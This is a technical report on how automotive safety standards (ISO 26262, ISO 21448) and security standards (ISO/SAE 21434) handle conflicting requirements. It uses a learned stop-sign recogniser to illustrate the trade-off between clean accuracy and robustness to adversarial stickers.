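# Resolving Conflicts Between Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness Requirements in Safety and Security Engineering

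## Safety engineering, security engineering and learned components

Safety engineering aims to keep a machine from harming people by accident, while security engineering aims to protect it from people who want to misuse, disable or deceive it. Cars and industrial machines need both, but separate teams usually do the two jobs, with separate standards and methods. Their requirements can conflict. For example, complex encryption protects the data inside a car, but as Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434*, it also adds delay, which can be dangerous when the data is a braking command.

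A newer form of the conflict between safety and security arises within single software components that engineers train on data instead of programming by hand. Security depends on such a component resisting manipulated inputs, but training it to do so often reduces its accuracy on ordinary inputs, which safety depends on.

A car that brakes automatically at stop signs shows most of the difficulties. A recogniser detects stop signs in images from a camera behind the windscreen, and a controller then brakes the car. The recogniser can miss a sign because the sun is low or because somebody has put a sticker on the sign to prevent detection. Either way, the car drives through the junction without stopping, but engineers need different tools for the two causes.

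Evidence that a system is safe against accidents is weak evidence that it is secure against attacks, because attackers adapt to the defence. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, illustrate this with message transmission. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line and attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message. If noise garbles a character, the checksum Bob computes no longer matches Alice's, and he knows something went wrong. Unlike noise, an eavesdropper who rewrites the message can adapt to this defence by computing a new checksum. Alice then needs a message authentication code, which works much like a checksum but requires a secret key to compute.

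### Hazards, safety goals and the ASIL

A hazard is a state of the vehicle that can lead to harm if the surroundings are unfavourable. In the example, the hazard is that the car enters a junction where it should have stopped. A crash also requires another car or a pedestrian in its path.

Carmakers work on hazards under ISO 26262, an international standard for functional safety. It deals with hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems malfunction, according to its vocabulary volume, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018). The central early step is the hazard analysis and risk assessment, or HARA. Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, carried out several of these for the US road-safety regulator, following the first edition of the standard. They listed the situations in which a car drives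 (48 of them for a lane-centring system, 201 for ordinary hydraulic brakes). For each hazard in each situation they then rated three things:

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
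| 3 | Survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
| 4 | – | High probability | – |

Exposure rates how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous, not how often the failure happens. Controllability rates whether the driver, or anyone else involved, could avert the harm by reacting in time.

The three ratings together determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), a grade from A (lowest) to D (highest). Engineers must apply stricter requirements and safety measures at higher grades. The standard provides a lookup table for the grade, which is equivalent to adding the three class numbers if none is zero. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower is classed as "QM", which means ordinary quality management is enough. A hazard takes the highest grade it receives in any situation.

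For the stop-sign car, the ASIL depends on controllability, because a side-on collision at a junction can kill (S3) and drivers approach junctions on most trips (E4). If an attentive driver can normally brake in time, C2 is defensible and the result is ASIL C. If nobody is paying attention, the rating is C3 and the result is ASIL D. Brewer and colleagues faced the same question for lane centring. They assumed C3 for highly automated cars, which may not even have a steering wheel, and split partly automated driving into two cases, one with an engaged driver and one without. Simulator studies they reviewed support this split. Drivers who had spent less than an hour under automation took 0.8 to 1.5 seconds longer to brake than when they drove themselves.

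Engineers derive safety goals from the HARA. These are the top-level requirements that prevent or limit the hazards. In the example, a safety goal might be "When automatic braking is active, the car stops at every stop sign." Every more detailed requirement, down to those for the camera's wiring, has to support a safety goal.

### Threats, cybersecurity goals and attack feasibility

Security engineers have a parallel procedure, the threat analysis and risk assessment, or TARA, under the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434. Its vocabulary is precise, and three terms from ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021) matter here. An asset is anything of value, such as the recogniser's output. A damage scenario is an adverse consequence that affects a road user. A threat scenario is a potential cause of it: a way in which somebody could compromise the confidentiality, integrity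 or availability of an asset and so bring the damage about. For the stop-sign car, the damage scenario is a collision at the junction, and the threat scenario is that an attacker alters the sign so that the recogniser's output is wrong. (The attacker in this case never touches the car, which is awkward for a standard about the electronics inside it.)

*Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026), a guide to the procedure, lists seven activities. Engineers identify assets, identify threat scenarios, rate the impact, analyse the attack paths, rate how feasible each path is, determine a risk value from 1 to 5, and decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk. A cybersecurity goal is the top-level requirement that addresses one or more threat scenarios, as a safety goal addresses a hazard. In the example, the cybersecurity goal is "Alterations to a stop sign do not keep the car from stopping."

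Impact has four categories (safety, financial, operational and privacy), each rated from negligible to severe. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) notes in a worked case that engineers take the criteria for the safety category from the HARA part of ISO 26262. The two procedures therefore rate the severity of a crash in the same way but assess its likelihood differently.

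A TARA rates attack feasibility instead of exposure. ISO/SAE define attack feasibility as the ease of carrying out an attack path successfully. The standard sets four levels, from very low to high, but leaves the rating method open. Its annex gives three example methods. One rates feasibility only by whether the attacker gets in over a network, from nearby, locally, or with physical access. Another borrows metrics from CVSS, a common scoring system for software vulnerabilities. The most detailed method adds up points for the time, expertise, equipment, knowledge of the target, and window of opportunity that the attack requires. A high total means low feasibility, because few people could carry out such a demanding attack.

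An attack's feasibility rating can change quickly, as sticker attacks on street signs show. Making the sticker requires only a printer, and most signs are unguarded, but finding a pattern that works may take an expert, weeks of effort and a copy of the recogniser. Once the expert posts the pattern online, people without that expertise can print it, and the attack's feasibility rises from low to high even though the car hasn't changed.

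Feasibility also depends on facts that the designer may not have. *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026), which applies the automotive procedure to energy storage systems, leaves feasibility unrated because the rating needs operational data from the particular site. It counts every threat as needing treatment, based on impact alone. This is cautious, but it provides no way to rank a less feasible threat below a more feasible one of equal impact.

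Above all, the feasibility of an attack does not determine how often it will happen. An easy attack may never happen because nobody has a motive, and a hard one may happen a thousand times in a week once a criminal group has paid for the research. A safety engineer can count how often cars approach junctions, but there is no comparable count for an attack that nobody has tried yet.

### When nothing is broken

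A recognition failure caused by low sun fits neither procedure. Suppose the late-afternoon sun is just above a stop sign, and the glare causes the recogniser to report nothing. The camera and wiring work and the software runs as its developers wrote it, so there is no malfunction for ISO 26262 to address, and there is no attacker either.

The industry wrote a further standard for such cases, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It defines safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in the specification or inadequate performance of the function as built. In the standard's terms, the low sun is a triggering condition, a specific condition of the scene that sets off the hazardous behaviour. The causes ISO lists include a function's inability to perceive its surroundings correctly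 and its lack of robustness to variations in sensor input, and ISO adds that these factors are particularly relevant to machine learning.

Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020), in *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, applied the 2019 forerunner of this standard to an automated highway system. Their example of the problem is glare that exceeds the limits of a front-facing camera. They found ten triggering events for the camera alone, including poor light, reflections, shadows, and objects that block the view. Engineers sort scenarios by whether the car handles them safely and whether anyone has thought of them. They then look for unsafe scenarios that nobody has thought of, and make them safe by changing the function or restricting its use. The industry experts Becker and colleagues interviewed thought it unlikely that anyone would ever find all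 the unsafe scenarios.

The SOTIF process assigns no ASIL. Some of those experts thought that safety goals had no place in it, but others disagreed, and Becker and colleagues derived one set of goals for both kinds of safety work. This makes sense for the stop-sign car because the goal of stopping is the same whether a cable breaks or sunlight interferes.

### Learned components

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data. To build one that recognises stop signs, developers collect many pictures, have people mark the signs in them, and run a training procedure that adjusts a model's numerical weights until its outputs mostly match the markings. Nobody writes down what a stop sign looks like at dusk, half hidden by a branch.

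For a conventional part, engineers write a document stating what the part must do and then test the part against it. For a learned component, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the specification is a set of training examples. This set is always incomplete, since nobody can photograph every sign in every light. The model may also learn a regularity that the developers never intended. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on the snow in the background.

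Engineers also cannot validate a learned component once and then adjust it freely. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, observe that further training changes the weights, which in effect respecifies the component's behaviour and makes earlier proofs and validations obsolete. If a security team retrains the stop-sign recogniser to resist stickers, the safety team's existing test results apply only to the old model.

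### Clean accuracy and adversarial robustness

Two quantities measure the competing demands. In what follows, x is a picture, y is its correct label ("stop sign" or "no stop sign"), and f is the recogniser, so f(x) is its answer for x. D is the distribution of pictures and labels that the camera records on the road when nobody interferes, mostly in daylight, with some rain and occasionally a low sun.

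Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on such pictures, or the probability that the answer is right for a picture drawn at random from D:

clean accuracy = P[ f(x) = y ], with (x, y) drawn from D

An input is "clean" if nobody has manipulated it, so a picture full of rain and motion blur can still be clean. Clean accuracy is an average, so errors in rare conditions may barely lower it. If low sun affects one picture in a hundred and the recogniser gets half of those wrong, clean accuracy drops by only half a percentage point.

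To define the second quantity, we treat the picture as a long list of numbers, one brightness value for each colour in each pixel. The attacker alters the picture by adding another list, δ, of the same length, so the recogniser receives x + δ. An attacker who could choose any δ could replace the picture with a photograph of a hedge, and no recogniser could find the sign in it. A definition of robustness therefore needs a limit, ε (epsilon), on the size of the change, written ‖δ‖. One common measure of size is the largest change to any single value. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, the attacker may shift every value by up to 8 steps in either direction, which a person would hardly notice.

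Adversarial robustness is the share of pictures on which the recogniser stays correct whatever the attacker does within the limit:

adversarial robustness at ε = P[ f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ], with (x, y) drawn from D

Robustness is difficult mostly because the definition requires a correct answer for every permitted change. There are astronomically many such changes, and a picture counts as a failure if even one of them leads to a wrong answer. Accuracy and robustness are equal when ε is zero. As ε grows, robustness can only fall or stay level, so it never exceeds accuracy. The definitions allow both to be high.

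Robustness is also harder to measure. Suppose a recogniser is right on 980 of 1,000 test pictures, and testers find a harmful change for 380 of those 980. Clean accuracy on the test is 98%, but robustness is at most 60%, because a cleverer attack might succeed on more pictures. Mathematical methods can prove robustness to some small changes, but according to the National Academies they do not scale to large networks, so engineers have to rely on testing. According to the same report, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench, a well-established public benchmark for resistance to attack, was not much beyond 70% as of 2025. That benchmark uses general photographs, so the figure does not carry over to stop signs, but it suggests that the problem is hard.

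The ε in this definition is poorly suited to stickers. A sticker changes a small part of the picture by a large amount, so a limit on the change to each pixel value would exclude it. The natural limit for stickers is the area they may cover. Using this limit changes only the definition's set of permitted changes.

### Accidental and chosen disturbances

Rain, blur and dirt also change the picture, sometimes far more than an attacker would. These disturbances do not depend on the recogniser, so engineers can sample them and average over them, whereas an attacker searches for the change that does the most harm. A recogniser may give the right answer for nearly all random arrangements of dirt specks on a sign and still fail on one. That arrangement barely affects the average, but an attacker will use it.

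Tests in bad weather and tests against attack cannot replace each other. The National Academies reproduce photographs of stop signs in harsh conditions that would cause trouble for a system trained on milder ones, and a model hardened against small, carefully computed changes may never have been trained on images of snowstorms.

### Two requirements for one recogniser

The requirements for the stop-sign recogniser can now take a definite form. The numbers are invented for illustration.

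- **Safety requirement:** in ordinary driving, the recogniser misses no more than 1 stop sign in 1,000.
- **Security requirement:** when an attacker has placed stickers on up to a tenth of a sign's face, the recogniser misses no more than 1 stop sign in 50.

Both requirements cover only missed signs, so they are narrower than accuracy over all pictures. They also need a cap on false alarms, because a recogniser that reported a stop sign in every picture would never miss one but would make the car stop constantly. The second requirement limits the damage given an attack, so it stays the same however many signs carry hostile stickers.

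Suppose the engineers have two candidate models. The first misses 1 sign in 2,000 in ordinary driving, comfortably within the safety requirement, but 1 in 3 under attack. The second was adversarially trained, meaning that its developers trained it on inputs altered to make it fail. It misses only 1 sign in 60 under attack, but 1 in 400 in ordinary driving, more than twice the rate the safety requirement allows. More data and training time do not produce a model that meets both the safety and security requirements.

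## What counts as a conflict between a safety requirement and a security requirement

Neither candidate model for the stop-sign recogniser meets both the safety and the security requirement, which appears to be a conflict. Engineers use "conflict" for several situations, some of which a faster chip or another month of testing would resolve. Here, it means that meeting a safety requirement makes a security requirement harder or impossible to meet, or the reverse.

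The definition applies to requirements, not events. If an attacker disables a car's brakes and causes a crash, safety and security have both failed, but their requirements did not conflict, because a car that resisted the attack would have been both safer and more secure. The definition should also exclude competition for a project's budget, because otherwise any two requirements would conflict.

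### Four relations between safety and security

*Modeling safety and security interdependencies with BDMP (Boolean logic Driven Markov Processes)* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou, 2010) describes four relations between safety and security, including conflict, which it calls antagonism. The standard example is a door lock, which keeps burglars out but can trap people in a fire.

In a conditional dependency, meeting a safety requirement depends on meeting a security requirement, or the reverse. For example, a machine's safety may depend on a backup system that takes over when the main one fails. Menon and Vidalis (2021) point out in *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts* that a break-in can disable such a backup. The machine then meets its safety requirement only as long as it meets its security requirement.

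Safety and security requirements are mutually reinforcing when work on one also helps meet the other. For example, Menon and Vidalis cite undefined behaviour, meaning operations whose result the programming language does not specify, as a flaw that makes software unsafe and more likely to be insecure. Removing it therefore helps meet both requirements.

Independence is the absence of any interaction. Arnaboldi and Aspinall (2022), in *Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties*, give the example of a server that goes down either because an attacker got in or because an engineer installed a faulty update. Either cause can bring the server down by itself, without affecting the other.

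A single measure can stand in more than one of these relations. A car's safety depends on authenticating brake messages, because this keeps attackers from sending forged commands. But authentication also takes time, which works against the requirement that the brakes respond quickly. Each relation holds between two particular requirements, so it is not much use to ask whether authentication in general is good or bad for safety.

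### Three ways to define a conflict

Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis*, define antagonism through unwanted events. Two such events are antagonistic with respect to a third fact if that fact always brings about at least one of them. For the door, the unwanted events are "locked in during a fire" and "attacker walks through the door", and the fact is whether the door is unlocked. Taken literally, this is too strict, because an unlocked door does no harm on a night without burglars. Kolb and colleagues also give a version in probabilities, which avoids the problem. With L for "the door is locked", and the vertical bar read as "given that", it requires:

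P(trapped | L) > P(trapped | not L)

P(break-in | not L) > P(break-in | L)

Locking a door makes a break-in less likely but makes it more likely that people will be trapped in a fire. Checking whether a design choice reduces one risk while increasing another is a good way to test that choice, but it cannot show whether a different design would avoid the trade-off. For example, a fire door with a push bar opens from the inside even when it is locked from the outside.

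Kolb and colleagues compared fourteen modelling methods and concluded that the interaction of safety and security is "still ill-understood". The methods mostly merged existing safety diagrams with existing security ones, and none introduced a new element for representing interactions between the two.

A second approach starts from the wording of the requirements. Sun, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Contradictions Identification of Safety and Security Requirements for Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, say that two requirements contradict each other if they apply at the same time and either impose opposite actions or states on the same object or put the same actions in a different order. In the paper's example of a difference in order, a chemical plant is under cyberattack. A security requirement may have the operators disconnect the reactor from the internet before they halt it, to protect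 information quickly, while a safety requirement has them halt the reactor first to limit physical harm.

The time condition is easy to check if at least one requirement always applies. If both apply only in certain circumstances, someone has to work out whether those circumstances can overlap. Sun and colleagues assume that the circumstances may overlap when both requirements address the same hazard or threat, and leave the remaining cases to human judgement.

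Their definition also covers contradictions within one discipline. For example, one safety requirement is that maintenance staff enter a damaged reactor to repair it, and another is that they keep away from damaged reactors. These contradictions also have to be resolved, but one team can do it with one set of methods.

The wording approach misses some conflicts. "Encrypt every brake message" and "deliver every brake message within 20 milliseconds" contain no opposite actions and no difference in order, but a slow chip cannot meet both. Under an older and looser definition, from Gu and colleagues in 2015, two requirements conflict whenever an action that one calls for harms the goals of the other. Sun and colleagues criticise this definition as inaccurate and incomplete, but it gives the right result for the brake message, provided somebody on the project knows that encryption is slow.

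The third approach concerns changes to a system. *From Bouncing Break-ins to Frictional Firewalls* (Arnaboldi, Aspinall and colleagues, 2025) uses a car's braking system as its example and starts from the system's HARA and TARA. Because engineers often carry out the two analyses separately, a security feature may compromise a safety requirement, or a set of requirements may be impossible to satisfy together. Arnaboldi and colleagues classify such interactions with a small logical framework that tracks whether a system still satisfies its requirements after a change. Their classification generalises feature interaction, the software engineering term for functions that work alone but not in combination. They suggest that the classification can help during design revisions even if nobody writes the requirements in formal logic.

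In practice, it is much easier to show that a design change compromised a requirement than to show that a set of requirements is impossible to satisfy. Suppose a braking system responds in time, but responds too late once engineers add authentication. One test is enough to show that this change broke the safety requirement. To show that no design can satisfy both the safety and security requirements, the engineers would have to rule out every alternative, including designs that nobody has thought of.

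Conflicts also differ in what would remove them, and on that basis it is useful to separate four kinds:

- In a **logical conflict**, no design can satisfy both requirements, so somebody has to change a requirement.
- In a **resource conflict**, both requirements draw on something limited, such as time on a data bus, and more of it would satisfy both.
- In an **evidence conflict**, a security change invalidates the tests and arguments that showed the system to be safe, and new evidence would repair the damage.
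- In a **response conflict**, safety and security call for different reactions to the same incident, as when security engineers want to shut a machine down and safety engineers need it to keep running.

Real cases are less tidy.

### Car doors

After a crash, a car's doors must be unlocked so occupants can get out and rescuers can get in. When the car is parked, they must stay locked to keep thieves out. If the two requirements are stated without these conditions, as "the doors are unlocked" and "the doors are locked", they form a logical conflict.

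Manufacturers avoid most of this conflict by attaching conditions to automatic unlocking. According to *Doors and Locks*, a page of a Mazda owner's manual, some models unlock all the doors about six seconds after an impact strong enough to inflate the airbags, but only while the ignition is on. Kia's *Door lock/unlock features* describes a similar system that also works when the vehicle is switched on. The designers may not have chosen the ignition condition for security, but without it a thief might open a parked car by hitting it hard enough.

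In Sun and colleagues' terms, the requirements no longer contradict each other because they no longer apply at the same time. Two small drawbacks remain. A crashed car is left unlocked at the roadside, which few people would object to, and both makers warn that the doors may fail to unlock in some cases, such as when the battery is damaged.

Deadlocks are a harder case. They disable the interior handles and unlock buttons of a parked car, so that a thief who breaks a window cannot reach in and open the door. The car website The Autopian names BMW, Subaru and Honda among the makers that fit them. But anyone the driver locks in by mistake cannot get out either without breaking a window. A condition such as "only when parked" does not separate the two requirements, because the thief and the trapped passenger pull the same handle of the same parked car. The designers would need a way to tell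 them apart, such as a sensor that detects people inside before the deadlock engages. A reliable sensor would remove the conflict, but with an unreliable one, any setting that trapped fewer passengers would let thieves steal more cars.

### Authentication and the brake message

Delay is the usual example of a resource conflict. In a made-up example, safety engineers allow 20 milliseconds between when the driver presses the pedal and when the brakes respond, and the existing parts use 17. That leaves 3 milliseconds to create and check an authentication code. If this takes 5 milliseconds on the current chip, the engineers cannot meet both requirements. On a chip twice as fast, it would take 2.5 milliseconds and they could meet both.

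Space in the message is also limited. On a classic CAN bus, the most common network inside cars, one message carries at most 8 bytes of data. If the braking data takes up 6 of them, 2 are left for the code, and an attacker who guesses at random has a 1 in 65,536 chance of getting it right with each forged message. A 4-byte code would cut that to about 1 in 4 billion, but it would require a second message, which uses bus time that other parts of the car also need.

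Menon and Vidalis describe a subtler conflict. Some attackers work out a secret key by measuring how long a chip takes to encrypt, and one defence is to add a random delay to each operation. Safety engineers, however, plan for the worst-case execution time, the longest a task can take. If the random delay varies between 0 and 4 milliseconds, it adds 2 milliseconds on average, but the safety team has to allow for all 4.

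In all these examples, changing the hardware could resolve the conflict. A team designing a new car can consider a faster network among other options, but a team that has to secure a million cars already on the road cannot replace their wiring. For that team, the same two requirements may be as incompatible as if they logically contradicted each other.

Part of the problem would remain even with a faster chip. Suppose a workshop replaces the brake controller, and the new part holds the wrong cryptographic key. When the driver presses the pedal, the controller receives a genuine command whose authentication code does not match. Security engineers want the controller to discard such commands because a forged one would look the same, but safety engineers want the car to brake. As with the deadlocked door, the difficulty is telling an innocent cause from a hostile one.

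### Patches and safety evidence

A security patch can conflict with safety even if it does the car no harm. Menon and Vidalis explain that anyone who alters a safety-critical system has to revalidate it, with a rigour that depends on how critical the system is. Yet security engineers have to keep patching as new threats emerge. Amorim, Schneider and colleagues write in the magazine *ERCIM News* that, ideally, nobody changes a safe system after its release, whereas a system may need a security update the day after it goes into production. A system becomes less secure as computers get faster, attackers develop new techniques and researchers find new flaws.

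Suppose revalidating the braking software takes ten weeks, and somebody discovers a serious flaw in it every eight weeks on average. The manufacturer can install each patch immediately, before confirming that the patched software is safe, or it can wait and leave a known flaw unpatched. On this schedule it will rarely have software that is both fully patched and fully validated. Faster testing would help, and so would a design in which most patches don't change the code that controls the brakes.

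The patched car may be exactly as safe as it was before, but the engineers lack the evidence to show it. This is why the case differs from that of a slow authentication code. Sometimes the engineers discover a real problem during revalidation, such as the patch delaying the brakes by 4 milliseconds, and then they have a resource conflict to solve as well.

Changes smaller than patches raise the same difficulty. Many systems have an allow list of the programs or senders they accept, and security engineers expect to update it regularly. According to Menon and Vidalis, under safety rules each update is a software change that requires an impact assessment. Some chips vary their internal clock speed so that attackers cannot learn secrets from their power consumption, and introducing that defence also requires an assessment. Safety engineers also prefer to leave programming tools unchanged while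 a system is under development, which may take years, so an attacker who knows this may have years to exploit a flaw in those tools.

Amorim and colleagues identify another conflict, over the use of off-the-shelf components. Safety engineers like widely used components because long use has revealed their design flaws and failure rates. But an attacker who finds a flaw in such a component can exploit it in every product that contains it.

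### Incidents with two right responses

On 4 October 2021, all of Facebook's services went offline for about six hours. Arnaboldi and Aspinall analysed the outage with a bowtie, a diagram with an unwanted event in the centre, its possible causes on the left and its possible consequences on the right. By their account, an engineer sent a faulty update to the company's main routers, and an automatic check failed to catch it. The company's DNS servers, which translate site names into network addresses, could then no longer find their own address, and a safety procedure removed them from the internet.

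At that point, engineers could log in remotely and repair the configuration, which suited an accidental fault, or close remote access, which would stop an intruder from doing more damage. Arnaboldi and Aspinall argue that only one of these remedies should have gone ahead. Both did, so engineers had to travel to the machines and repair them on site.

This is a reconstruction after the event. Nobody attacked Facebook in this account, and the attack in the diagram comes from a generic example of a server break-in. "Safety" here means protection against accidental failure, not injury. The case still shows how a response conflict can stay hidden. A company can have good procedures for both repairing faults and shutting out intruders, and the two will conflict only when something goes wrong and nobody knows why.

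Menon and Vidalis note that security teams may respond to an attack by switching the system off and restoring a backup, while safety-critical systems rely on graceful degradation, losing functions step by step but keeping the essential ones. If a car's steering assistance shuts down on a motorway bend because its software has detected an intruder, the shutdown could stop the attack but cause a crash. Security teams may also let an attack continue for a while to gather information about the attacker or protect more valuable assets, whereas safety engineers see no benefit in letting harm continue.

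### Where conflicts arise in the life of a system

The examples from Menon and Vidalis belong to a larger taxonomy, with some twenty entries arranged mainly by the stages of a system's life. They meant it to alert developers to places where a conflict is likely. A selection:

| Stage | Safety practice | Security practice |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Use several different systems, so that no single failure is fatal | Expect an attacker to target the backups as well |
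| Requirements | Avoid artificial intelligence in the most critical systems | Use it to monitor critical infrastructure for attacks |
| Design | Accept long supply chains if they bring diverse components | Keep supply chains simple, since each supplier is a way in |
| Design | Encrypt only where the benefit justifies the added complexity | Encrypt all sensitive data |
| Operation | Isolate a faulty part only once the wider system is in a safe state | Quarantine a compromised part for analysis |
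| Operation | Publish accidents and near misses | Restrict details of an attack that is still going on |
| Risk assessment | Predict failures from past data | Expect the likelihood of attack to change with motive and opportunity |

Menon and Vidalis stress that an entry in the taxonomy does not prove that a particular system has that conflict. They also left a case study for later work, so the taxonomy does not show how often each conflict occurs or how serious its consequences are.

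The entries on risk assessment are not conflicts in the sense used here, because two teams can calculate risk differently and still write requirements that one design satisfies. Safety engineers commonly multiply likelihood by consequence and treat the two as independent. Menon and Vidalis explain that this is wrong for attacks, because a larger reward attracts more attackers. The difference in method becomes a problem when the teams do have a conflict and need to compare the risks on each side.

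Few of the remaining entries are logical conflicts. Most concern limited time, outdated evidence or the reaction to an incident. In these cases, engineers can at least look for a design or schedule that serves both safety and security.

### The stop-sign recogniser

The stop-sign case is clearly a conflict under Kolb and colleagues' probability test. The design choice is whether to use adversarial training, which makes the recogniser miss more signs in ordinary driving and fewer under attack. It is less clear what kind of conflict this is.

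In the cases of the deadlocked door, the mismatched brake command and the Facebook outage, the right action depended on whether the cause was innocent or hostile. Accuracy and robustness requirements don't have this kind of response conflict, because the right action at a stop sign is the same with or without a sticker on it. Both requirements are for the recogniser to report the sign, so they don't contradict each other under the wording test of Sun and colleagues.

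Retraining creates an evidence conflict because it makes the earlier safety tests obsolete. But repeating the tests would not be enough to resolve the conflict, because the new results would confirm that the retrained model misses too many signs in ordinary driving.

The closest match may be a resource conflict over the model's weights, since a single set has to serve both requirements. For the brake message, engineers can count the milliseconds, divide them between the two teams and calculate how fast a chip they need. But nobody knows how to reserve part of a model's weights for ordinary driving and part for attacks, or how to calculate how large a model would satisfy both requirements.

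More data and training time did not help. This does not establish a logical conflict, though it may suggest one. A perfect recogniser would meet both requirements, and an attentive driver has little trouble recognising a stop sign with stickers on a tenth of its face. The engineers don't know whether a trained model could also meet both.

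## What the standards say about conflicts, and which one covers attacks on a learned component

The engineers still have to decide which of the two imperfect recognisers to put in the car. The safety goal and the cybersecurity goal both came from procedures in international standards, ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434. These standards require the safety and security teams to communicate, but neither has a rule for what happens if the teams still disagree.

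It is also not obvious which standard covers the sticker attack. ISO's newer documents on perception and AI mostly extend its safety standards and contain little about attackers.

### The duty to communicate

A company that claims to comply with a standard must meet its requirements, which use the word "shall". Notes, examples and "informative" annexes only explain the requirements. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 2* (2018), the volume of ISO 26262 on management, rules out reading informative text as a requirement. Most of the standards' text on conflicts is informative and therefore not binding.

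ISO 26262 first addressed cybersecurity in its 2018 edition. According to *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022), that edition covers only the interface between functional safety and cybersecurity. Sabaliauskaite, Bryans and colleagues (2024) write in *TOMSAC* that the standard requires companies to identify how the two disciplines interact and to set up communication channels between them. A carmaker could comply without following the guidance on that interaction, which is in an informative annex of about two pages.

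ISO/SAE 21434 has a matching requirement that a company identify the disciplines that interact with cybersecurity and maintain channels for exchanging information with them. The standard mentions conflicts only in an example of what the teams might exchange, which includes "cybersecurity requirements conflicting or competing with functional safety requirements".

In the stop-sign project, the security team could use such a channel to tell the safety team that the adversarially trained model misses 1 sign in 400 in ordinary driving. The safety team could reply that the limit is 1 in 1,000. Both teams would then have done what the two standards require without getting any closer to choosing a model.

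Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, in *Synchronisation of an Automotive Multi-Concern Development Process*, examined how a company could follow ISO 26262, the 2019 forerunner of ISO 21448 and the final draft of ISO/SAE 21434 at the same time. They found that the standards require cooperation but offer little guidance on how to put it into practice. They propose that teams compare specific documents at eight points in a project and follow an agreed procedure for trade-offs. Four of the points fall in design and four in verification and validation. None falls in the development of individual hardware and software components, where Skoglund and colleagues expect less need for coordination if the teams have already dealt with inconsistencies. That seems reasonable for a brake controller, but the conflict over the recogniser only appears when somebody trains the component and measures it.

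The standards allow the security team to compromise more than the safety team. Under ISO 26262, a company must meet every requirement unless it can show that the requirement does not apply or it has a reviewed rationale for not complying. Under ISO/SAE 21434, a company may retain a risk if it records a justification, and it may omit much of the prescribed development work for threats with the lowest risk value. A project manager who wants to end a dispute quickly may therefore find it easier to have the security team accept a risk than to have the safety team drop a requirement.

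This difference is in paperwork, though, and does not mean that safety comes first. ISO/SAE 21434 still requires the company to argue that the remaining risks are not unreasonable. A sticker that could cause a fatal crash has a severe impact, so the company could hardly justify retaining the risk unless the attack were very difficult.

Some evidence suggests that companies have not filled the gap themselves. Sabaliauskaite and colleagues cite a survey of European automotive organisations, published in 2018, most of which did not actively consider the dependencies between safety and security requirements. The survey predates ISO/SAE 21434, so practice may have improved. Researchers have not supplied many answers either. A 2020 review examined 68 methods for developing safety and security together and found that 49 did not address how to resolve conflicts.

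### The same sticker under different standards

A security requirement can conflict with other requirements only if someone is responsible for writing it. A team working under ISO 26262 has little reason to write one for attacks on a learned component, because the standard excludes the nominal performance of electronic systems. A recogniser that gives a wrong result because of a sticker or low sun has not malfunctioned.

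ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, covers the low sun but excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate a system's intended use. It does cover reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver relying on an assistance system more than the manual allows.

The boundary therefore depends on intent. Suppose a football fan puts a club sticker on a stop sign and the pattern happens to confuse the recogniser. The sticker is a triggering condition, like low sun, and the SOTIF team has to deal with it. If an attacker puts an identical sticker in the same place to cause a crash, it is a cybersecurity threat and outside the scope of ISO 21448. Skoglund and colleagues divide the work the same way, assigning malicious misuse to ISO/SAE 21434 and performance limitations to ISO 21448.

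Safety engineers have used the exclusion to leave attackers out of their work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a complete safety case for a learned pedestrian detector that triggers emergency braking. It does not discuss security because SOTIF excludes antagonistic attacks. This reading of the standard is correct, and the paper states the omission openly, but a reader who wants to know whether the detector is safe on a real street would also need a separate analysis of attacks.

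*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) reaches a similar result with a different method. Engineers show, one concern at a time, that an AI system is free of known weaknesses, including "lack of robustness". In the paper's worked example, the risk analysis rated the likelihood of anyone crafting adversarial inputs as negligible. The engineers then needed evidence of robustness only against natural disturbances, such as dust on the lens, provided that a team with expertise in safety, AI and the application approved the argument.

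The word "likelihood" is the weak point, because a TARA rates how feasible an attack is, not how likely it is. An engineer who dismisses an attack as unlikely is predicting people's motives, and even if that prediction is right today, it may be wrong once an attack pattern appears online.

Some researchers have nevertheless used the SOTIF process for attacks. *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (2021) argues that the standard's idea of a performance limitation can be applied to them. Engineers can ask which parts of the system fail if an attacker compromises a sensor, then modify the function and repeat the analysis, just as they would for glare. Because ISO 21448 excludes attacks, a company can comply without this analysis, but the standard doesn't prevent a company from doing it voluntarily.

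### The standards for AI in vehicles

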